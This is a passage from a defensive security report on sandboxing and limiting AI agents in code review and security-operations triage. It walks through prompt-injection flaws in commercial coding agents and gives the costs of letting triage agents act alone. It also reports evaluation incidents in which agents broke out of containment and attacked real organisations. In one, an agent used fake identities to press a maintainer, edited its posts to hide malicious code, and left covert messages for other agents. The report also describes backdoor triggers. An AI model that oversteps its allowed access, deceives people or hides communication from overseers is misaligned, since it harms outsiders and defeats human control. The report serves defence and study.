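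1. Inside the sandbox, the agent sends its change with a limited credential made for the broker.
2. The broker checks the credential and the request. For example, it checks that the change is going to the one branch (a separate line of development) that the owner chose.
3. The broker attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The real token never enters the sandbox, so neither an attacker nor the model can steal it from there. This would have protected the keys taken in Comment and Control. However, a misled agent can still use the broker to send a harmful change to the permitted branch.

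| Layer | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Commands that read or write outside permitted folders | A kernel flaw, or a tool that runs outside the restrictions |
| Container | Access to the host's other files and processes | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Most attacks that rely on the host's kernel | A flaw in the virtual-machine software, or a folder shared with the host |
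| Egress allowlist | Connections to unapproved destinations | Data sent to an approved destination |
| Credential broker | Theft of the real credential | Misuse of a request that the broker permits |

### Three failures shown at Black Hat

At Black Hat USA in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that all the agents had the same fault. The software marked something as safe at one stage, and a later component used it with more authority than the first decision had allowed for.

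When Google's Gemini CLI agent ran without a person present, as it does in a build pipeline, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, including ones that an outsider had supplied in a pull request. According to Novee's account in The Hacker News, those settings could make the agent's software run commands on the host before the sandbox had started, so the sandbox could not limit them.

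Google rated the problem 10 out of 10 for severity. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), also covers a second fault, in which Gemini CLI ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted shell commands when running in a mode that approves every tool call automatically. An owner who had allowed only a command for printing text had in effect allowed every shell command. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the advisory as CVE-2026-12537.

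The corrected version loads a project's settings only if the owner has marked the folder as trusted, and it enforces the command list in automatic mode. But Google tells owners who review strangers' code to secure the workflow and then mark the folder as trusted, so their protection still depends on securing the workflow properly. It's safer to keep an agent's settings somewhere that a pull request can't change. Owners should also test that a forbidden command fails, since a rule in a settings file may have no effect.

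Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for Claude Code's web-reading tool, so the tool could open any page there without asking the user, even if the owner had restricted the agent's tools. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that these pages included repositories controlled by attackers. An injected instruction could make the agent encode data in its choice of which files to request, and the attacker could then read the data from Hugging Face's download counts. The attacker didn't need access to the company's network or to Hugging Face's private records.

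An owner who approves a website that anyone can post to also approves the pages strangers put there. Any public trace of a visit can carry data out of the sandbox, so a tool that only reads web pages can leak secrets. It's safer to copy the few files an agent needs into the sandbox in advance.

In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) calls the flaws in all three agents critical, but OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives this one a medium score of 6.0. It was the last of three ways Meged found into Claude Code's pipeline. Anthropic fixed the first two, but Meged found another after each fix, even after Anthropic had removed the agent's shell.

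OpenAI's repository ran Codex twice in the same working folder, with more privileges the second time. The first run read text from outsiders and could write to AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for project instructions. An attacker could use the first run to leave instructions there, and the second run would load them as trusted. Codex's protection for its own settings folder didn't cover AGENTS.md, which is an ordinary project file.

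OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Owners of similar workflows have to make the same change themselves, and Underhill reports Novee's warning that such workflows may still be vulnerable. A new sandbox for each run gives little protection if the owner copies the old files into it. Only results that ordinary software has checked, such as a list of line numbers, should pass from a less trusted run to a more privileged one.

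Coding agents from other companies have had related problems. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious project could use a flaw in six assistants to break out of the folder the agent was meant to stay in. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, the flaw could give an attacker remote control of a developer's machine. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated its severity high or critical and fixed it, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

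### Open internet access without an attacker

In July 2026, agents in a routine test attacked people outside the test, although nobody had planted a backdoor or injected an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given the agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

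AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

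AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible to complete without going beyond it, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought the instruction necessary.

None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and it kept them away from AISI's other systems. It did not protect the open-source project, because AISI had allowed connections to the whole internet. AISI found the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when an agent's use of the anonymity network Tor set off a general security alarm. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

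OpenAI and Anthropic had similar breaches in their own tests, with different network settings.

| Tester | Intended network access | Why the agents got further | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open internet | AISI had permitted it | A real software project and its maintainer |
| OpenAI | An internal service for installing packages | The agents found an unknown flaw in that service | Hugging Face's production systems |
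| Anthropic | None | A configuration error left the internet open | Systems belonging to several outside organisations |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its breach on 21 July and published a technical report in August. Its agents were supposed to find and exploit software flaws in a benchmark, but some looked for the answers online instead. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's research network that fetched software packages.

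On 9 July, an agent escaped from its container and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet, so the separate layers worked as intended at that point. The agent then used a flaw in Artifactory to get out. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

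The package service was reasonable to allow, and OpenAI had included it partly to avoid direct internet connections. But it could make connections that the agents could not, so anyone who took control of it gained its wider access. An egress allowlist is only as strong as the services on it. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment, moved high-risk work into virtual machines, and added two independent layers of network control, so that a single failure should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

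OpenAI also had early warnings. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, using credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Any service that two sandboxes can write to may carry messages between them, so isolation between agents is worth checking as well as isolation from the internet.

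Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests by an outside partner. The prompts falsely told the models that they had no internet access. In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, including one that belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further.

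At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and changed its assessment. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. When its researchers replayed the PyPI case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the case, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

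Anthropic's records make the error in its network settings more important. Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access does not block the connection, and may have helped the models dismiss what they saw. An owner can test the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each job. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

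These tests are a poor guide to how often a deployed security agent would do the same, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the benchmark. Still, a SOC agent with open egress could plausibly overstep without any attacker's help, for example by probing a stranger's server to find out who controls a suspicious address. If ordinary software looks up the address and returns the owner's name, the agent doesn't need internet access.

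### Harm through permitted actions

A sandbox has to leave open whatever channel the agent needs for its work, which is how Copilot could push stolen credentials to GitHub in Comment and Control. An alert triage agent depends even more on such channels. It may never run a command on its own machine, since its tool calls take effect in the SIEM or on employees' laptops. Requests to close an alert and to isolate 500 laptops are both short messages to an approved address, so putting the model in a virtual machine limits neither. The owner has to limit them through the agent's permissions in the SIEM and EDR.

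Deleting the sandbox after each job has a similar limit. This removes files and programs that an attacker left inside, but it doesn't undo changes made outside it, such as closing an alert or commenting on a pull request.

### A code reviewer with no network access

Suppose a company downloads a model it can't audit and runs it on its own hardware to review pull requests for a private product. The following design is illustrative.

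1. A developer opens a pull request. Trusted software outside the sandbox records which version of the code it will review.
2. The software starts a new virtual machine and copies in the model, the source code and a list of the changed lines. The source is read-only. The reviewer's instructions come from a separate store, so a file such as AGENTS.md in the pull request is only text to review.
3. The virtual machine has no network connection and holds no credentials. Before copying the source, the software also scans it for passwords and keys that developers have left there by mistake.
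4. The model can search and read the files but can't run the project's code. It has ten minutes to return up to ten findings. Each consists of a changed line's number, one of 20 types of flaw and one of three levels of severity.
5. The software rejects anything outside this format. It turns valid findings into prewritten comments and passes them to a broker, which can only comment on this pull request.
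6. The software deletes the virtual machine and everything in it.

This design would block the routes used in the Black Hat cases. A pull request can't change the reviewer's settings, the model can't contact any website, and no working folder survives for a later run. If the downloaded model file contained ordinary malware that ran on loading, the malware would also start inside the virtual machine and could escape only through a flaw in the virtual-machine software or in the program that reads the findings. That program should therefore be small and strict.

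The findings could still leak a little data. If a pull request changes 1,000 lines, each finding is one of 1,000 × 20 × 3 = 60,000 possibilities. Ten findings in a chosen order can carry about

10 × log₂ 60,000 ≈ 159 bits

or 20 bytes. At that rate, an attacker who could read the comments would need about 1,000 reviews to copy a 20-kilobyte source file. But a key of 40 random letters and digits contains only about 238 bits, so two reviews would be enough to leak one. Removing secrets from the source therefore matters more than making the output slightly narrower.

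The restrictions stop the reviewer from running tests or looking up newly discovered flaws in the packages a project uses, but other software can run the tests in a separate sandbox and copy in a fresh list of known flaws every night. The more serious loss is that a comment such as "possible missing permission check, line 214" doesn't explain the problem. Free text would help the developer, but it would also let a misled model write a persuasive false explanation or pass an injected instruction to another agent that reads the comments. The company might allow free text if only its own staff read the comments.

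These limits don't ensure that the review is correct. Suppose an attacker removes a permission check and adds a code comment claiming that another part of the program now performs it. The comment may mislead the model, or a backdoor may make the model ignore this kind of change. In either case, the sandbox works as designed, but the model returns an empty list, which is a valid answer.

The model could also report ten false problems in every pull request until developers stop reading its comments. The company can run a conventional code scanner alongside the model to check the code independently, although the scanner may also fail to detect a missing permission check. When the model reports no problems, the company should not display a green "passed" mark, because a busy developer could take it as approval.

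## Which security decisions may a model make alone?

A model that reviews code can be useful without deciding anything, because a developer still has to merge the change. In a SOC, an alert may arrive at three in the morning, when an agent that can only advise has to wait for an analyst. An owner who wants a faster response has to choose which decisions the agent may make alone.

### Ranking decisions by reversibility and reach

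The table ranks six common SOC decisions by how easy they are to undo and how many people a wrong decision would affect, starting with the safest to hand over to a model.

| Decision | How someone undoes it | What one mistake can affect | May a model decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an alert | Delete the note | Anyone who relies on it, including other agents | Yes |
| Raise an alert's severity | Lower it again | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Yes, up to an hourly limit |
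| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it through the EDR | One employee's working day | Yes, up to an hourly limit |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One employee, or every program that uses a service account | Only ordinary employees' accounts, up to an hourly limit |
| Close an alert | Reopen it, if anyone thinks to look | The response to a whole intrusion | Only for chosen kinds of alert, with later checks |
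| Push a rule to every machine | Withdraw the rule, then repair whatever it broke | The whole company | No |

Undoing a security action may not undo its effects. If an agent kills a suspicious process, Windows can start the program again, but the contents of the process's memory are lost, and they may have held the only evidence of what the intruder did. Isolating the computer from the network instead leaves that memory intact. Disabling an administrator's account is normally easy to reverse, but during an incident it could lock out the person needed to re-enable it.

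### One faulty update from a defensive tool

An outage in July 2024 showed the danger in the table's last row, although it involved no language model. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. Part of the sensor works inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe and block almost anything, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors new rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. On 19 July, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

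CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The first rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor did not read the missing value. A rule in the July update required a particular value there, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the rule because it was also written for 21 values.

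CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospitals' internet services and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most of the hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% had outages of more than 48 hours. The researchers inferred the cause from the timing, so a few of these disruptions may have been unrelated.

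CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages and let customers delay them, but the rules skipped those stages because they were configuration data. An agent's owner could make the same mistake by forbidding the agent to change code but letting it write detection rules or prevention policies, which can stop as many machines as a code change can. CrowdStrike now sends rules to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers control when and where they arrive. Rules written by an agent should be released the same way, with a person approving each step beyond a small test group.

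Microsoft has since changed how security software works with Windows. Since April 2025, antivirus vendors have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to sign their Windows drivers, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that vendors in Microsoft's programme also commit to releasing updates gradually and testing their incident response. In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which can send a repair to computers that no longer start, so staff don't have to visit each one.

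On 17 November 2026, Microsoft made its Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11. The platform lets security products monitor and block activity from user mode, where a crash normally affects only the program itself. Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight vendors that plan to use it, including CrowdStrike, whose Falcon is due to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027. However, Microsoft still supports other companies' kernel drivers, and CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection. A similar crash is therefore less likely but still possible.

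These changes limit the damage from software that crashes, but not from software that correctly carries out a bad decision. If an agent pushed a rule that blocked the company's payroll program, a user-mode product would block it on every machine without any fault in Windows.

### The case for letting a model act

Security operations centers often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025). The paper cites research with false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports with rates of 40–45%. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing 10,000 alerts takes about 1,700 hours, or more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Few companies have that many analysts, so some alerts get only a glance or no review. A fair comparison weighs the model's mistakes against the alerts that tired analysts misjudge or never open.

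Waiting for an analyst also gives attackers time to spread. CrowdStrike reports that criminals take less than 30 minutes on average to move beyond their first foothold. Attackers can also use agents, as the automated account that attacked seven GitHub repositories in February 2026 did, and agents can work at any hour. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) timed two of Google's models on alerts from a simulated company. A small Gemini model took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds, so an agent could respond before an analyst had finished reading the alert, although this helps only if the agent's verdict is right.

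AI agents have triaged alerts well in some tests. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. *SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from general operational data, not from the same cases. If 1% of 10,000 alerts were real, an agent with these measured rates would leave analysts about 2,700 alerts to read and would wrongly close about three real ones.

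*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts using Microsoft's agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Random assignment makes the comparison more convincing than a customer testimonial, but the trial measured analysts working with the agent, not the agent closing cases alone.

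An independent field study found a smaller gain. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They built an agent that could search logs and draft reports but not change anything. In the study's last few months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, and the researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time. The analysts chose which tickets to give it and estimated how long manual work took, so the saving across the whole queue is uncertain.

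### Where triage without a person goes wrong

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and had each agent investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

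The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, although they might only have searched the wrong hour or machine. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which none of their searches returned a record. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though an analyst would check an escalated alert but might never see a dismissed one.

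Canale found similar losses with newer models. When Gemini 4 or the smaller Gemini model judged every alert alone, it removed about 90% of the false alarms but left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected with no open alert. The losses increased when attackers put cover stories in fields they controlled.

These results don't necessarily conflict with SIR-Bench's 97.1%, because the agents, attacks and available evidence all differed. An owner can't assume that the best published figure will apply to a different network.

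### The case for asking a person

An analyst often knows things that no tool records. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues' agent was uncertain about 15 alerts that analysts closed as harmless, all from the same detection of a tunnelling service. Such a tunnel looks suspicious in a corporate network, but students at this university often set one up on their own devices. Across all 108 tickets, analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They deleted its recommended action from 34 reports. In two of these, someone had already taken the action, but in most of the others, an agent with permission to act would have done something an analyst thought unnecessary. Nobody independently rechecked the analysts' decisions, so some may have been wrong.

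Approval protects the company only if the person examines the request. Parkinson and colleagues report that users approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many don't. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide.

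Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software developers may keep approving requests out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust in the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method. A refusal in a security operations center should therefore block the outcome, such as disconnecting a particular server, and not just the requested command.

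Even an attentive reviewer may trust the model too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A security operations centre creates the same incentive to accept the model's answer when agreeing with "false positive" takes one click and disagreeing requires a written report.

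There is some evidence that trained staff do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the effect was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it. Bono also found that analysts did not simply accept the Microsoft agent's verdicts of "malicious". But accepting a wrong verdict of "harmless" is a different mistake, and one that benefits an intruder.

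The design of an approval request matters. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). While Banstola and colleagues' agent reported its evidence as text, analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks, because they had to repeat each search to be sure the result was real. After the researchers had ordinary software attach screenshots of the original search results, the analysts used the agent on 105 more. An approval request could likewise include the original EDR record, the machine's owner and the services that depend on the machine, all fetched by software that the model cannot influence.

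Analysts could also record their own verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, while an AI system's explanations can increase it unless they are easy to check. But analysts who decide first have to do the triage themselves, so a SOC has time for this only on its most serious decisions.

### Can another model give the approval?

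A second model would save the analyst's time, but it needs to work separately from the first. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. The paper then presents AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges the evidence. The judge corrected 31 proposals and didn't change any correct ones to wrong ones.

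The reviewer also needs the power to stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents played the members of a security operations center. The lead agent isolated the wrong server. The analyst agent identified the right one and objected, but the agent standing in as lead replied that it had no authority to change the target, so the error was not corrected.

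If both agents run on the same unauditable model, a backdoor or a persuasive log entry could affect both. A second model can reduce ordinary errors, but an owner shouldn't count it as an independent person.

### Should the EDR agent isolate the machine?

Suppose an agent finds signs of an intruder on a computer and can disconnect it immediately or wait for an analyst. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real, L the extra loss from waiting, and C the cost of isolating the machine needlessly. On average, acting is cheaper if

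p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the probability that a machine is compromised is p = 0.3, and the loss from leaving a compromised machine connected is L = $200,000. The expected loss from waiting is then $60,000. If the machine is a laptop and isolating it needlessly costs $500 in lost work, the expected cost of acting is $350, so the agent should isolate it. If the machine is a domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins for a Windows network, a needless isolation could stop the whole company and cost $2 million. The expected cost of acting is then $1.4 million, so the agent should wait.

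Solving for p gives C/(L + C), the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost. The table keeps L at $200,000 and adds a file server for comparison.

| Machine | Cost of needless isolation | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | 0.25% |
| File server | $50,000 | 20% |
| Domain controller | $2 million | 91% |

For a laptop, the agent could be wrong in the great majority of cases and still save money, so the result does not depend much on the exact figures. The result for the domain controller is more sensitive, because an intruder who controls that server may soon control the network. If waiting would cost $5 million instead of $200,000, the expected loss from waiting rises to $1.5 million, and isolation narrowly passes even at p = 0.3. Keeping someone on call who can decide within minutes makes L smaller, so the company can avoid choosing between two such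 expensive mistakes.

The agent's own confidence is a poor estimate of p. Canale fine-tuned a small model for triage, and every version gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The company should instead estimate p as the share of past alerts of the same type that turned out to be real.

The most harmful errors may come from ordinary business activity that looks like an attack. *SecODD* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sees hundreds of files being renamed on a critical server, a common sign of ransomware, and disconnects it. The cause is an approved data migration, and disconnecting the server interrupts a service that customers use. The paper proposes giving the agent less authority when it can't see the schedule of planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of machine.

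A second sign can change the calculation only if it is strong and comes from a separate source. To raise p from 30% to the 91% needed for the domain controller, it would have to be about 23 times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. A second alert set off by the same renamed files as the first would barely raise p.

The formula assumes the agent is trying to help. A hijacked agent could isolate healthy laptops as fast as the EDR accepted its requests, and at $500 each, isolating 10,000 laptops would cost $5 million. If the EDR, or software in front of it, allows only five isolations an hour, the agent can cause at most $2,500 of damage an hour. Over an unattended weekend of 60 hours, this would still come to $150,000, so reaching the limit should also alert a person. The limit has to cover the whole company, since an attacker could otherwise get around it by using several agents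 or sessions. The agent should also be unable to isolate the SOC's own laptops, because the first five isolations could otherwise disconnect the people who would respond.

This cap also limits the response to a real attack. If ransomware reaches 50 laptops, the agent can isolate only five in the first hour, and an analyst has to approve the rest, perhaps as a group. Reconnecting a machine should always require a person, even though it only reverses the agent's action, because an intruder would want the machine back online.

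### Why closing an alert is different

A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly isolated laptop, because an employee whose laptop stops working will call the help desk. Closing an alert can therefore be a bigger decision than it looks, even though it disconnects nobody and takes one click to reverse.

Accuracy is also less informative when a model closes alerts. If 99% of alerts are false, a program that closes every alert is 99% accurate. Measuring the share of real attacks that a model misses avoids this problem, but the result is still an average over the attacks in the test. An intruder who can choose some of an alert's details, such as a username or a file's description, looks for the ones most likely to make the model close the alert, so the model may miss that intruder's attacks more often than the test average.

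If a model with a 3% miss rate made independent mistakes, it would close all five alerts from one intrusion about once in 40 million intrusions. But it may close all five if the intruder has found a cover story that nearly always works, or knows the trigger of a backdoor, and its average accuracy over thousands of other alerts would hardly change. The intruder can search for such a cover story in advance on a similar model, without experimenting on the company's own SOC.

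An attacker can also choose the details of a false alarm to make an agent isolate healthy laptops, but the owner can cap that damage at five laptops an hour. A cap on closed alerts doesn't limit damage in the same way, because one wrongly closed alert may hide an intrusion that costs the company millions.

Closing an alert also needs much stronger evidence than leaving a laptop connected for a few minutes. If a ten-minute review costs $10 and a missed intrusion costs $200,000, closing an alert without review saves money on average only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 20,000. At SIR-Bench's rates, if 1% of alerts are real, about 1 in 2,500 closed alerts would be real. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because many real alerts concern minor or failed attacks, and a serious intrusion usually sets off several alerts. Still, even good average accuracy may not justify closing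 alerts without further checks.

Training can make a model wrongly close more alerts. Canale used reinforcement learning to improve a small triage model, with a reward that favored closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. In all six runs, the share of alerts the model wrongly closed for attack types absent from its training rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects the reward caused this but could not confirm it. Buyers of triage agents usually can't see what reward the vendor used.

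### Making a wrong closure less costly

An owner can let the model raise an alert's severity but never lower it. An injected instruction then can't move the alert below the level that the SIEM's rules assigned. However, analysts still have to read the whole queue, just in a different order. Alerts that the model doesn't raise also drop behind those it does, so an attacker could trigger decoys that the model ranks above the real alert. Limiting how many alerts the model can raise would help, as would reserving some of the analysts' time for alerts it hasn't raised.

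Another option is to use fixed rules to bar the model from closing certain alerts. Canale's complete system sent severe and high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated companies, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the other 25 attacks. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

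That result did not fully hold up. In three new simulated companies, Gemini 4 hid four attacks. The rules were also weak against types of attack that Canale had not used to tune them, and the system detected only 14 of 81 such attacks. Canale's simulation also had more complete logs than most real companies have. Fixed rules protect only the alerts that their authors thought to include, and each added rule sends analysts more false alarms.

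Owners can also require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, as in AIDA. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the simpler agents. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. A more varied set of attacks would be a better test of AIDA's evidence requirement.

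Analysts can review a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose a model closes 1,000 alerts a day. Checking 5% of them at ten minutes each takes about eight hours, or one analyst's full shift. If five of the closed alerts belong to one intrusion, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Checking 20% raises the chance to 67% but needs about four analysts. Sampling is better at finding a repeated fault than at stopping a particular intruder, who may have finished before the review. Ordinary software should choose the sample, and the reviewers should start from the original records without reading the model's explanation.

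A less demanding precaution is to reopen closed alerts automatically when a new one concerns the same account or machine. An intruder would then have to suppress every alert, because any left open would reopen the others. Busy accounts would cause many needless reopenings, and the method fails if the intruder moves to an account that the SIEM can't connect with the first.

### Where products and published schemes draw the line

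Products differ in what they let an agent decide. Microsoft's triage agent can close alerts, and CrowdStrike's Falcon MCP Server can let a model change policies on many machines. Gravwell, which sells a platform for analysing security data, released five agents in September 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit* that they cannot delete anything, however a customer configures them. But customers can grant them write access, which lets them create and modify items, and Gravwell relies largely on written instructions to prevent misuse. Gravwell's vice president of research told Smith that a model "can choose to ignore" such instructions.

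Published schemes set stricter limits. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets an agent take reversible containment steps after a second agent has checked the evidence, but reserves irreversible network changes for a person. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that manage cloud software, also considers where the action takes place. An agent may read anything without approval and make changes freely on a development system. On a live system, it needs approval to make changes and may not delete anything.

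*SENTINEL-RL* would let an agent isolate a laptop by itself, but a strict reading of *Containing the Autonomous Operator* would require it to ask first, because an employee's laptop is a live system. The cost calculation favours letting the agent isolate laptops alone and making it ask before isolating servers, so an owner should set the rule by the type of machine as well as the type of action.

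*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes software that ties each approval to an exact tool call and gives it an expiry time, so an agent with permission to isolate one machine can't use that permission to isolate another. The software also limits how many changes an agent can make in a given period. It hands the incident to a person after repeated failures or refusals, or when a change doesn't help with the problem that prompted it.

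A scheme based only on reversibility would treat closing an alert like editing a ticket, since both take one click to undo. Owners who adopt such a scheme should list closures separately. They should also record, as Patel recommends, whether the model acted alone or a person approved its suggestion. Those records can show which analysts accept nearly everything and how often people later reverse the model's decisions. When the vendor replaces the model, the owner should withdraw permission to act alone until the new model has built up a record.

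## Can an audit put a limit on the risk?

A record of correct decisions is evidence that a model is safe to use, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose an owner runs n independent tests and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

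After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A SOC that handles 10,000 alerts a day, with about three tool calls for each, makes roughly ten million calls a year, so up to 10,000 of those could still be failures. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the owner would need 30 million clean tests.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Last month's alerts are a fair sample of ordinary work, but they may not contain the text a future intruder will write or the input that triggers a backdoor.

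### Searching for a trigger at random

Let q be the chance that a random test contains the trigger. The chance that n tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger is one particular pair of words from a list of 30,000, and each test tries one pair, q is about one in a billion. A million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. The auditor would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance.

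Testers can also catch a backdoor when it fires without its trigger. SilentCall, which uploads a user's credentials once the date reaches 2026, occasionally fired early. When the models always chose the most likely next word, five of the six poisoned versions made the malicious call on 0.2–0.6% of requests with earlier dates, and the sixth never did in 1,000 requests. In 2025, an owner who tested one of those five with the real date and checked every tool call would have needed roughly 500 to 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious call, while an auditor who thought to change the date to 2026 would probably have needed only one.

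### Backdoors that nobody can detect

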